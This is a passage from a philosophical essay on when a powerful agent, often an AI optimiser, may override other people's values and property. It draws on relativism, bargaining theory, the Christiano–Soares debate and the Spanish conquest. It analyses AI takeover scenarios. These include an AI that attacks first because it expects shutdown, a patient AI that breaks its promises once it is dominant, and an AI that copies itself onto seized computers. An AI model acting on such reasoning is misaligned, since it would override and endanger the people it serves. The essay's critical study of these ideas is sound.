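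Williams adds that if societies have ultimate moral disagreements, they can also disagree about how to treat outsiders, so a society of conquerors isn't misunderstanding morality when it approves of conquest. It can also be rational not to accept a strange practice. The sacrifices at the Aztec temples horrified Cortés's soldiers, and Williams thinks their horror showed that they saw the Aztecs as men, not wild animals. He agrees that many people have interfered abroad ignorantly and brutally, but argues that relativism can't explain what was wrong with it.

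*Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* (Ressler, 2008) reports a 1976 argument by Geoffrey Harrison that reaches a similar conclusion. Relativism is a theory about moralities that an observer can hold without taking part in any of them, whereas tolerance is something participants practise. Harrison thought people confuse the two because relativists like to say that one morality is "as good as" another. If this means that the two are equally consistent, nothing follows about how to treat anyone. If it means that they are *morally* as good, the speaker is making a moral judgement as a participant, and people with a rival morality may reject it.

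Harrison's main example is a doctor whose young patient needs a blood transfusion that the parents refuse on religious grounds. The doctor may hope to avoid the moral question by leaving the decision to them, but he still has to decide whether he should leave it to them. Similarly, the prisoner among the slow aliens can't avoid choosing by pointing out that no values are correct.

Ressler adds that someone who regards all moralities as equals may tolerate them, or despise them all, including his own. He may also treat the others as an athlete treats worthy rivals and try his best to beat them, and an optimiser could easily choose this response.

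In 1984, David Wong tried to rescue the link between relativism and tolerance by adding what he called the justification principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains that, under this principle, we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose our morality includes a right to free speech, while another society restricts its press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, facts and logic may not be enough to show that society it is mistaken. In that case, we can't justify interfering, so we shouldn't.

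This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the principle, which would give the same result for any disagreement that nobody can resolve, even if one side were objectively right. Wong also took the principle from Kant, who wasn't a relativist. A relativist who adopts it has to admit that it may hold only for societies that accept it, and a society of conquerors presumably doesn't. Wong later argued that *any* adequate morality must include "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people who disagree, because one function of morality is to help people cooperate. This later argument is more promising, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it relies on the non-relativist part of Wong's theory.

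Anti-realism might still seem to favour compromise. David Enoch, in *How Objectivity Matters*, starts from the idea that people should settle mere clashes of preference impartially. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other to see a film, they should take turns or toss a coin. Enoch argues that if moral disputes are also just clashes of preference, two researchers should do the same when they disagree over whether to run a painless experiment on animals or a slightly cheaper one that makes the animals suffer. Tossing a coin over that would be absurd, so he takes the example to count against anti-realism.

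An anti-realist can reply that an impartial solution would have to consider the animals, who have much more at stake than either researcher. A coin toss would also be far too generous to the optimiser, giving it an even chance of taking over a house that belongs only to Maria. The friends can toss a coin because the afternoon belongs to both of them.

### If some values are correct

Now suppose there are correct values and the agent knows them. In an earlier essay, *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith imagines that the correct values are those of a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure in the world as possible. This utilitarian can correctly tell a paperclipper that it is wrong, but it isn't obvious that he may order it to start producing pleasure.

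The essay relies on Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command, which Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If you are standing on my toe, I can counsel you by telling you that the world would be better by your own standards if you moved. I can also command you to get off, which I have the authority to do.

Someone who turns down chemotherapy may be making a dreadful mistake. His friends can plead with him, but knowing that he is wrong doesn't seem to entitle them to give him orders (though Carlsmith thinks such cases are complicated). If a group of bored men are beating up a homeless man, any passer-by can order them to stop. We may be just as sure that the patient is wrong as that the gang is. The difference is that the patient is deciding about his own body and the gang is attacking someone else's.

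So the second inference needs the further premise that knowing the correct values gives one authority over people who don't. Realism doesn't imply this premise, and the correct values might contradict it. As Carlsmith remarks, Christians can think their religion is true without approving of inquisitions. If the correct values include people's right to run their own lives, anyone who knows them knows not to impose the rest. Act consequentialism would permit the agent to impose the correct values, but a realist needn't be a consequentialist.

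### Many real goods

*Value pluralism*, which people mainly associate with Isaiah Berlin, is a kind of realism that seems more compatible with restraint. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, divides it into three claims, which are that there are many kinds of genuine good, that no person or society can have them all, and that there is no common scale for comparing them. To illustrate the second claim, James Bond can't combine espionage with a quiet family life, and a life of courtly chivalry needs an aristocracy. Unlike many relativists, pluralists think that such lives can be good even if the society around them disapproves, and that some other ways of life are simply bad.

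If pluralism is true, the optimiser was wrong to score Maria's stamps and Jim's television on a common scale. Calling two such lives equal wouldn't help. If a monk's life and a politician's were exactly equal in value, giving the monk a slightly better dinner would make his life the better of the two, which is hard to believe. A correct ranking would therefore leave some pairs of worlds unranked, and an agent's claim to have found the best world might make no sense. This is a serious objection to an agent that claims W is better, but not to one that says only that it prefers W.

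Berlin thought pluralism helps explain why freedom matters, since people have to choose between goods that no formula can rank. The political philosopher John Gray, who wrote a book about Berlin in 1995, doubted that pluralism supports liberalism. Liberty is only one of many goods. If nothing ranks it above piety or solidarity, a society can give up some liberty for their sake without making a mistake. Baltzly presses a similar objection against later pluralists, who seem forced to accept some illiberal political systems as legitimate.

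Gray's doubt gives outsiders a reason not to force liberty on a traditional society, but it gives that society's rulers little reason to leave a dissenter alone. Neither the rulers nor the dissenter can claim that their way of life is worth more than the other's. Pluralism may also give no reason to leave the peaceful paperclippers alone, because a pluralist can decide that boxes of paperclips aren't among the genuine goods.

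### Lewis's conditioners

An agent can also exercise power by shaping what people value. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that this is always tyranny unless there are objective values. He used the Chinese word *Tao*, or Way, for the objective morality that he thought traditions all over the world had recognised.

Lewis thought that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. Whoever controls the aeroplanes decides who may fly in them and where they drop bombs. Each generation also has some power over the next. He imagined a future generation that knew enough psychology and biology to give its descendants whatever values it liked. A few hundred "Conditioners" in that generation would choose the values of the billions who came afterwards.

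Teachers have always tried to form the characters of the young, but in Lewis's view they used to think that the values they taught also bound them. He compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. A Roman father who tells his son it is noble to die for one's country, and believes it, is passing on what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

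The Conditioners can't be guided by duty, because they are deciding whether anyone will still have a sense of duty. Lewis thought that once they had explained away every standard above themselves, the only motive left would be "I want", which is also where the prisoner's argument started. He concluded that people need a belief in objective value if they are to rule without tyranny or obey without being slaves.

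Carlsmith finds this disturbing, since some people now expect AI to give our generation much the same power. But he points out that the argument is no evidence for realism. If anti-realism made all influence tyrannical, we would have a reason to wish it were false, but that wouldn't make it false. If tyrants talked themselves into believing in the Tao, their subjects would be just as unfree, and the tyrants would be slower to notice. The argument would also make too many people tyrants, since an anti-realist who teaches her son to be brave relies on her own values as much as the Conditioners rely on theirs.

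Lewis also seems to assume that anyone who sees values as part of nature will treat other people as raw material. Carlsmith replies that such a person can still love trees or refuse to eat meat. She can also refuse an offer to make her enjoy cruelty, because she cares about what cruelty does to people. Lewis would object that she is then using her present values to judge those same values. That is true, but if anti-realism is correct she has no other standard to use, and she can understand this and still decide.

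### Making Bob and altering Alice

Carlsmith's next reply returns to the boulder, whose path decides which of two people will exist. This time they are Alice, a paperclipper, and Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to be alive. Choosing Bob overrides nobody's values, unlike breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewiring her brain to be like Bob's. Carlsmith credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with showing that our choices about future generations nearly always affect *which* people will exist. So a lot of what Lewis calls conditioning is closer to creating Bob than to rewiring Alice.

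Lewis might answer that Bob is still a slave, because somebody else decided what he would want. Suppose Bob's creator hands him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Carlsmith thinks Bob chooses freely, because nobody threatens him, he can think for as long as he likes, and he could have paperclips if he wanted them. Similarly, if you found out that a powerful being had created you so that you would end up with your present goals, you could still leave your job or join a circus as easily as before. Carlsmith's position is a form of *compatibilism*, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. People who reject compatibilism will say that Bob isn't free, but they will have to say the same about everyone whose choices have causes, so the Conditioners aren't the reason Bob lacks freedom.

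This seems right about Bob's origins, but his freedom also depends on what his creator does afterwards. If the creator keeps a device that could rewrite Bob's values at any moment, Bob has a master in Pettit's sense, even if nobody ever switches it on.

It can also be wrong to create someone who is free and happy. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies wouldn't complain, but people alive now could, because they had hoped for some say in the future. A creator may owe its creatures resources and rights that it can't provide, or discover too late that it chose their values badly. Training an AI can turn into altering Alice, because a partly trained system might already have values.

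### Telling argument from conditioning

Carlsmith thinks Lewis identified a real difficulty for anti-realists. Realists who argue about morality can say that both sides are looking for the truth. An anti-realist can help a paperclipper see what follows from its own values, for example that a certain factory wastes steel. But if she wants it to care about happiness instead, no fact will lead it there from its current values. Whatever changes its mind then looks like another way of operating on it from outside.

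He answers that some ways of changing people are still much better than others. It matters whether they agree to the conversation, understand what it may do to them and can leave. The method matters too. Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, is happy for other agents to try to change his values with thought experiments, but would be very unhappy for them to use gradient descent on his brain. (Engineers use gradient descent to adjust a neural network's internal settings, little by little, until it behaves as they want.) Realists need this distinction too, because rewiring Maria's brain until she believed the true morality would bypass her judgement just as completely.

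A very persuasive agent makes the distinction harder to apply. If it can predict which thought experiment will make Maria love Mozart, her consent to a chat doesn't protect her much. One test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. A drug could make her love Mozart or hate him, whereas an honest argument about whether fish feel pain depends on what fish are like. But arguments about what ultimately matters may have nothing comparable to depend on, and a good enough speaker could perhaps win them from either side.

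With young children there may be no settled values to respect. If parents didn't teach their daughter to share, she might grow up to admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and to despise such lessons. Carlsmith suspects there is often no fact about what a small child is like "at heart", because she is partly an agent and partly clay. Her parents can't wait for her consent, since saying nothing about sharing would shape her too. They can't rely on her later gratitude either, because successful conditioning would also produce it. He thinks adults are partly clay as well, and that friends, lovers and artists are always shaping one another.

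It may be more useful to compare how much power parents and Conditioners have. Lewis was thankful that real children had been too obstinate for the educational schemes of Plato and Locke. A child also learns from friends, teachers and books that her parents didn't choose, and she can eventually move out. The Conditioners would control all these influences, for everyone and permanently. That is a good reason to object to them, and it applies equally to Conditioners who believe in the Tao.

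### The chance of being wrong

Uncertainty gives an agent a different kind of reason to hold back. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people who silence an opinion are assuming that they can't be mistaken. He gave the example of Marcus Aurelius, who was perhaps the wisest ruler of his time but persecuted the Christians. Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgements, for instance when they collect taxes. He replied that we may act on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it, but this doesn't entitle us to stop people from trying. An agent that remakes a whole society does stop them, because it removes the people and ways of life that might have shown it was wrong.

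The value of waiting depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Suppose an optimiser thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its new world would be better by 10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be worse by 50. If it acts now and can't go back, it gains 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Suppose instead that it first spends a year finding out which is true, and loses 1 point through the delay. It can then go ahead only if the new world would be better, so it gains 8 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 1). With these numbers, it should wait unless it is more than 98 per cent sure that the new world would be better. It would have much less reason to wait if it could easily reverse the takeover, but takeovers are hard to reverse because the new ruler controls the means of reversing them.

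In *Humble Superintelligence*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes building superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble AI would take seriously the possibility that someone less able is right, as a philosophy professor can when a student disagrees about Kant. A cautious one would take a small step, then pause to see what happened. A multilateral one would seek the approval of humans and of other AIs with different goals before acting, without manipulating them to get it.

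Schwitzgebel objects that standard consequentialism makes everyone "a decider for the world". If one person acting alone can bring about an outcome, a single supporter is enough, even if 99 per cent of people oppose it. The risk grows quickly with the number of powerful agents. If there are 100 of them, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should take over, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will reach that conclusion.

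Schwitzgebel also suggests that a superintelligence might regard humans as a nature lover regards wild animals, and leave them alone. A reader, Jared Harris, worried that this attitude could lead the AI to preserve people's natural beauty against their wishes, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The multilateral part of the proposal seems safer, because it requires the AI to ask people what they want.

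All these reasons get weaker as an agent's judgement improves. They are also weak against an agent that claims only to want something. If anti-realism is true, a paperclipper that has reflected carefully and still wants paperclips isn't mistaken about their value, so it only needs to be sure that its methods of making them will work.

Finally, suppose an agent is certain that its world would be better and that nothing will go wrong, and is right about both. It would lose something by waiting, without learning anything. Other people would still have good reason to keep it from power, since they may be unable to tell it apart from an agent that is equally certain and wrong. But the agent itself knows that it isn't wrong. Mill had a further argument that would apply even here, which is that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, and not because it is the best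 in itself. Maria can make this argument about her stamps even to an optimiser that is right about how happy they make her.

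## Peace, bargaining and unequal power

An optimiser may not care that Maria's way of life is her own, or about any other moral reason for leaving her alone. Someone who wants to restrain it can still try to show that fighting her would serve its goals less well than leaving her alone. This argument would be very useful if it worked, because the optimiser would only need to compare the outcomes.

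### What a fight is worth

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders who know this ever fight. In his example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), and both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than $30.

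The model also works when one side is stronger. Suppose an optimiser and a town both want the same 100 units of land. The optimiser would win a war with probability 0.9, and the fighting would ruin 20 units whoever won. On average, war would leave the optimiser with 72 units (0.9 × 80) and the town with 8 (0.1 × 80). Any split that gives the optimiser between 72 and 92 units is therefore better for both than war. This range is 20 units wide because that is how much land the war would ruin.

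Now suppose the optimiser would win with probability 0.999 and the fighting would destroy only 0.1 units. War is then worth about 99.8 units to the optimiser and about 0.1 to the town. Both still prefer peace, but only on terms that give the optimiser between about 99.8 and 99.9 units, which leaves the town between about 0.1 and 0.2.

None of these calculations depends on who owned the land. Even if the town owned all of it, the optimiser would rather fight than get nothing, so to avoid a fight the town would have to hand over at least 72 units in the first case and nearly everything in the second. A mugger, too, would rather be handed a wallet than fight for it. The model gives a strong agent a reason not to fight, but no reason not to take others' property by threat.

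The town does better if it can make war more destructive. If fighting would ruin 90 units, it would be worth only 9 to the optimiser, so the optimiser would do better to accept 10 units than to fight. The town might do this by mining its own fields, though it would also have to convince the optimiser that it would set off the mines.

### Why bargains fail

Rational agents may still fight if they have different information. If both people dividing the $100 are sure they would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate their strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. The Russians underestimated the Japanese forces, but Japan couldn't simply correct them. The Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own army, and revealing its plans would have made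 it harder for Japan to win.

Agents may also agree about everything and still be unable to trust each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Meeting every day doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later.

In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either person, so no split of the $100 can give both of them enough to prefer peace. If the first attacker wins only 65 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $45, and neither person gains by attacking if each gets between $45 and $55.

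Changes in power cause a similar problem. Imagine an older power and a rising one that share 100 units a year for two years. Each side loses 20 units if they fight a war, and the winner takes everything from then on. The older power would win this year with probability 0.7, but next year with probability only 0.1. By fighting now, it can expect 120 units (0.7 × 200 − 20). If it keeps the peace, the rising power can give it at most 100 this year. Next year it won't be able to bargain by credibly threatening war, since it would lose more units by fighting than it could expect to win.

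The declining power therefore fights now. Both sides would have preferred a peaceful split of 130 units to one side and 70 to the other, but that would require the rising power to give up 30 units next year, when nobody could make it do so. As Fearon points out, the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than a later attack.

Powell (2006) traces several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. He also revises Fearon's view that war can be rational when the prize, such as a throne, can't be divided. Two claimants might both prefer tossing a coin for the throne to fighting a war, but the toss settles the dispute only if the loser accepts the result.

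Self-interest may therefore fail to keep the peace with a fast-growing agent, because the calculation can give the side that is falling behind a reason to attack while it still can. People who expect an AI to overtake them may be in that position, and so may an AI that expects people to shut it down next year.

### Agents that keep their word

The older power wouldn't need to fight if it knew that the rising one would keep its promise. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that becoming trustworthy in this way is rational even for a selfish agent. In outline, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, an agent benefits from being disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition, because it gains more from dealing with them. Gauthier called such an agent a *constrained maximiser*. It keeps fair agreements with similar agents even when it could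 gain by cheating, whereas a *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever it would gain by doing so.

Suppose a deal gives Ann and Ben 3 each if both keep it and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever Ben does, Ann gets more by cheating. But if Ben can tell that she is a cheat, he will cheat too, and she will get 1 instead of the 3 that honest people get from each other. If she can fool honest partners half the time, she averages 2.5, still less than 3. She gains by cheating only if she fools them more than two-thirds of the time.

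But once Ben has kept his side of the deal, Ann can get 4 by not keeping hers. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. This is hard to accept in general. Being disposed to take furious revenge might benefit you, because nobody would dare to cross you, but that doesn't make revenge sensible once somebody has crossed you.

Gauthier's argument also covers only partners whose cooperation is worth having. He accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. If the optimiser can take everything it wants from Maria by force, it doesn't need her trust. Gauthier tried to prevent this by requiring that nobody enter a bargain with gains they had made by coercing others. But mutual advantage doesn't seem to give an agent with overwhelming force a reason to accept that rule.

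### Trading with people who disagree

Disagreement can make a bargain possible. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes exchanges that people with different moral views all think make the world better. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Greg very much wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul very much wants Greg to give to the poor. Paul gives up meat, and in return Greg gives 1 per cent of his income to a charity that fights poverty.

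If Greg and Paul had exactly the same priorities, they would have nothing to exchange. So wanting the world to be different can be a reason to make someone an offer. The optimiser could find out what Maria would accept in return for an hour of Mozart a day.

Such deals require a lot of trust. In *Counterfactual Trust*, jefftk (2014) observes that each person has to trust the other both to keep their promise and to be honest about what would have happened without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Greg gets nothing in return for keeping his side of the deal.

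Threats are a problem here too, as they were when people could trade their rights. Someone could take up a cruel hobby so that others would pay him to stop. Telling a trade from extortion requires some idea of what people are entitled to before they bargain.

### The power of tolerant societies

Scott Alexander thinks tolerance is much stronger than it looks. In passages Carlsmith quotes, he pictures it as Elua, a god of flowers and free love whose enemies keep having unfortunate accidents. Alexander admits he doesn't fully understand why tolerant civilisation keeps surviving.

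Carlsmith mentions some fairly ordinary reasons, such as that free societies are more attractive to live and work in and that secure boundaries save people from wasting resources on conflict. Many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. This is real evidence, although the Soviet Union, which was not tolerant, also did much of the fighting against Germany.

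It is also evidence about societies that need willing people. In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Steven Byrnes suggests several ways in which cooperation might stop being advantageous, without committing to any of them. A ruthless agent can keep its promises while it needs a good reputation, then break them once it can get away with it. Few humans do this for long, because ruthless people tend to be impulsive. An AI might be both ruthless and patient, and could outcompete more scrupulous agents.

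Attacking may also become easier than defending. For example, microscopic machines that ignore everyone's boundaries may be simpler to build than ones that respect or protect them. And an AI that wants help may not need to win allies or share the gains, because it can run more copies of itself, just as a government that could copy its best physicist wouldn't need to attract others. The AI might even run those copies on computers taken from its rivals, which Byrnes compares to zombie films, where the victims join the attackers.

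Byrnes wondered whether AIs could replace old-fashioned trust by reading each other's programs. The difficulty is proving that the program one hands over is the one that is actually running. Carl Shulman replied that two AIs could openly build a third one from scratch, with the aim of carrying out their deal. They would then take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts. It could also inspect their secrets to check what each had claimed, without passing the secrets on. (Wei Dai credits the idea to Tim Freeman.)

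Shulman's proposal addresses both of Fearon's problems, because the third AI could check private information and enforce promises. The older and rising powers could build it this year and have it hand over the 30 units next year. But both sides must be able to tell what they are building, which would be difficult for humans working with a much more capable AI. They also have to build it before the rising power is strong enough to take everything, because after that, the rising power has no selfish reason to give an enforcer anything.

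### Truces and principles

Rawls used the term *modus vivendi* for a peace that depends on the balance of power. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have ended the toleration if it had become strong enough. People who tolerate each other on principle would continue to do so even if one group became dominant.

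At first, the toleration of French Protestants also depended partly on their military strength, because the Edict of Nantes let them garrison some of their towns. The Crown ended that privilege in 1629 after defeating them in war, so they could do little to resist when Louis XIV withdrew their right to worship.

A truce can still be worth having. Rawls hoped that people who began by putting up with each other might come to value the arrangement for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks that humans and AIs may have roughly comparable power at some crucial stages, when tolerance would have practical benefits for both. It would be a good idea to use such a period to establish an arrangement that could last even if power became unequal.

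An agent that restrains itself on principle also has an advantage in bargaining if others can recognise its restraint, because they have less reason to attack it before it grows more powerful. But this advantage comes from its willingness to hold back even when doing so no longer benefits it. If the optimiser sees restraint only as a safe way to become dominant, Maria has little reason to expect restraint once it is.

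### Too weak to bargain

Thomas Hobbes thought people were equal enough in strength for everyone to need peace, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered a case without this equality. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't apply to them and they could own no property.

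If justice is only an arrangement for mutual benefit, Hume's conclusion seems right. Many people will think this conclusion shows that justice must be something more, since the weak creatures would surely have a complaint if we took their homes. Arguments from bargaining can't support that complaint, although the moral arguments for restraint might.

Even very unequal agents can gain from trade. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) uses this point in arguing that markets and democracy would still be the best institutions in a distant future full of AIs. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 bricks or 100 baskets in an hour, while Ann can make 2 bricks or 1 basket. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 bricks for each basket it makes, while Ann gives up only 2. If she sells it a basket for 5 bricks, she gets 5 bricks for an hour's work instead of 2, and the AI gives up 5 bricks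 for the basket instead of 10.

This gives the AI a reason to trade with Ann rather than ignore her, but taking her workshop might be better still. If it could use the site to run a copy of itself that made another 1,000 bricks an hour, it would gain far more than the 5 it saves by trading. Goldstein and Salib accept that human wages could fall if AIs and people compete for scarce inputs that people need to live. They add that if the gap in intelligence became too wide, communicating with humans might cost more than human work was worth.

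In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that an AI completely indifferent to us would still destroy us, because it could use the matter in our bodies and surroundings for something else and would have no reason to leave it alone.

### A trillionth of the universe

In an online exchange with Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such an AI might well be slightly kind, meaning it would spend a tiny part of its resources on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of theirs this way. Soares agreed that a trillionth might be enough to give existing people an enjoyable future, if the AI spent it in precisely the right way.

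Christiano's main evidence was that humans, the only minds of this sort we have seen, have some kindness. He therefore found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less. Various accidents of evolution may have made us kind, but he saw no reason to think training was less likely to make AIs kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave in ways that people like.

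Soares replied that there are many ways of caring about what weaker agents want, and that most of them wouldn't go well for us. For example, an AI might grant foolish wishes that ruined the people who made them. He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If we met young aliens, he guessed, we would try to teach them the meaning of friendship rather than just give them what they wanted.

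Christiano answered that if most people found the aliens hated this help, they would try something else. He thought only some utilitarians might continue, at least before reflecting. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what people would want after reflection to notice that they didn't want to die. Soares moved a little in his direction and became more open to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but warp them into something it preferred.

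Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought it would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody. His argument seems good enough to show that nobody should be nearly certain of extinction after a takeover. But one example of a kind species is a poor reason to rely on the next one being kind. Soares's worry also applies to the optimiser that wants to improve Maria's taste in music, since it cares about her but would still override her. Even if it cared in exactly the right way, she would depend on its generosity, as Hume's weak creatures depended on ours.

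### Keeping the balance

It may be safer to prevent anyone from becoming that strong. L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, notes that increasing welfare and protecting people's spheres have usually gone together, as they did in the abolition of slavery. The blogger worries that AI will by default do more for welfare than for freedom, and that the two will stop going together as technology becomes more powerful.

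The proposed remedy is to speed up technologies that protect freedom, such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which are mathematical techniques for proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. States could use them to check that others were keeping a treaty without learning their secrets. This would help with private information, but a state that found cheating would still need some way to respond.

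No Set Gauge also admits that freedom can undermine itself. If people may compete however they like within their own spheres, some may become strong enough to invade everyone else's. Preventing this takes a government with considerable force, and anyone who wants power will then try to control the government.

A series of essays that began in 2025 treats the arrival of AI as a time to renegotiate the basic rules of society. It opens by imagining ten million alien refugees who crash on Earth and can't leave. Humans and aliens have different needs and values, and must work out together how to live. The author thinks nobody should discover the right values and impose them from outside, because people make values their own partly by arguing about them.

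The refugees would have little bargaining power, so the story depends on the humans being willing to negotiate. With AI, humans may be the ones who need the other side's goodwill. According to the series, rulers have always needed huge numbers of people to work, fight and carry out orders. AI could take over many of these tasks and leave most people with much less influence.

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic, partly because liberal societies have survived earlier predictions of disaster. Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, but democracies built welfare states. One of their arguments uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth. The poor don't trust the offer, because the rich could withdraw it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise much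 harder to break, as an enforcer would have done for the older power.

The rich have no selfish reason to make the offer if revolt is impossible. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that rulers who depended on AIs might have to bargain with them. But cheap weapons of mass destruction would endanger everyone and give governments an excuse for constant surveillance, and the AIs might use their bargaining power to win concessions only for themselves.

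Goldstein and Salib also argue that permanent control of the future would require an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder to create one. If a single company owned all AI labour, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. This is plausible while officials and soldiers can still make the company obey. History is less reassuring about a company whose machines could defeat the army, because earlier rulers and industrialists always needed other people's cooperation.

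Goldstein and Salib accept that present institutions may have to change. To stop AIs from swamping elections with copies of themselves, for example, they suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs reproduce.

They also compare liberalism with a plan for a small, well-meaning group to seize power. In their invented example, the group has a 20 per cent chance of success and would then achieve 50 per cent of the best possible future, an average of 10 per cent. Liberal institutions would achieve 45 per cent for certain. With these numbers, even someone who cared only about results should leave the institutions alone. If the group were more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding, the same calculation would favour seizing power.

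## When what others do justifies stepping in

People who seize power or invade another country usually say that they did it to rescue somebody, and seldom admit that they simply wanted the world to be different. Rescue is a better reason for using force. Police can justifiably break down a man's door if he is torturing his children, but peaceful paperclippers hurt nobody. Carlsmith observes that when liberals accept entering someone's sphere by force, it is often to stop another violation inside it, such as child abuse in a home or genocide within a state.

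Perhaps a simple rule is that force is wrong if other people's ways merely seem worthless to us, but may be right if they harm someone who doesn't consent. (Self-defence is a separate matter, and few people dispute it.) The rule is attractive, but past conquerors also used it to justify conquest.

### The Spanish conquest

By the late 1530s Spain had overthrown the Aztec and Inca empires. In *De Indis* (1539), a lecture at the University of Salamanca, Francisco de Vitoria asked what could have given Spain the right to do this. He began by arguing that the peoples of the Americas owned their land and had lawful rulers, even if they were sinners and unbelievers. They had marriage, magistrates, laws and trade, he said, all of which require reason.

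Refusing Christianity was therefore no ground for war, even if Christians had explained it well. Vitoria argued that belief has to be voluntary, and that frightened people will only pretend to believe. Christian rulers also couldn't punish "sins against nature", the theologians' term for practices such as sodomy and cannibalism. The rulers would be relying on the pope's authority, which didn't extend to people outside the Church. Besides, every country has plenty of sinners, so if sin justified conquest, kingdoms would change hands every day.

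Yet he did accept that the Spaniards could use force to save innocent people from human sacrifice. On this view, outsiders may go to war to protect the victims, but not to punish the practice as a sin. This limits what they may do, because their task is finished once the victims are safe, whereas someone punishing a sin would consider how wicked it was and may take land as a penalty.

Other parts of the lecture were more favourable to conquest. Vitoria thought Spaniards had a right to travel and trade in the Americas. If the inhabitants resisted this by force, and every milder response had failed, the Spaniards could eventually take their cities and depose their rulers. He did not quite accept or reject the idea that Spain might govern them for their own good because they couldn't run a proper state, but he insisted that this must really benefit them and not just the Spaniards. Even with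 that condition, the idea is still the optimiser's case against Maria applied to a continent, and it fits badly with his own evidence about the inhabitants' laws and magistrates.

In 1550 and 1551 a panel of theologians and officials met in Valladolid, on the orders of Charles V, to hear Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and Bartolomé de las Casas argue for and against conquest. Sepúlveda was a scholar who had translated Aristotle, and Las Casas was a friar and former bishop who had spent much of his life in the Americas. Sepúlveda gave four reasons for conquest. He argued that the inhabitants were guilty of idolatry and other grave sins, and that they were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, who needed wiser people to rule them. He also argued that conquest would make it easier to convert them and would save the victims of human sacrifice.

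Only the argument about sacrifice concerns unwilling victims, and it is the hardest to dismiss. Glen Carman, who studies theories of just war from this period, identifies three replies in Las Casas: that the wars were a worse evil than the sacrifices, that almost every society had at some time made the same excusable mistake, and that human sacrifice didn't violate natural law. Las Casas reasoned that people everywhere feel they owe God the best they have, and that nothing is more precious than a human life. People without Christian teaching could therefore sincerely believe that they owed God a life.

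This may show that a priest who sacrificed a captive didn't deserve punishment, but it doesn't show that others had to let him do it. If a man sincerely believes that his neighbour is a demon and attacks him with an axe, bystanders may stop him even if he isn't to blame.

The argument about the wars is stronger, because those who make it can accept that the victims matter. Sepúlveda claimed that the Aztecs had sacrificed over 20,000 people a year. Las Casas replied that the number was fewer than fifty, and that the higher figure was an excuse for conquest. Suppose the fighting killed 100,000 innocent people. Ending the sacrifices would save as many within five years if Sepúlveda was right, but it would take more than two thousand years if Las Casas was.

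Vitoria also held that a war must not cause greater evils than it prevents. But the numbers of people killed and saved aren't all that matters, because the innocent people whom the soldiers kill haven't agreed to die for the people they save. A war of rescue is therefore subject to the same constraint that forbade Ann to rob Maria to prevent five other break-ins.

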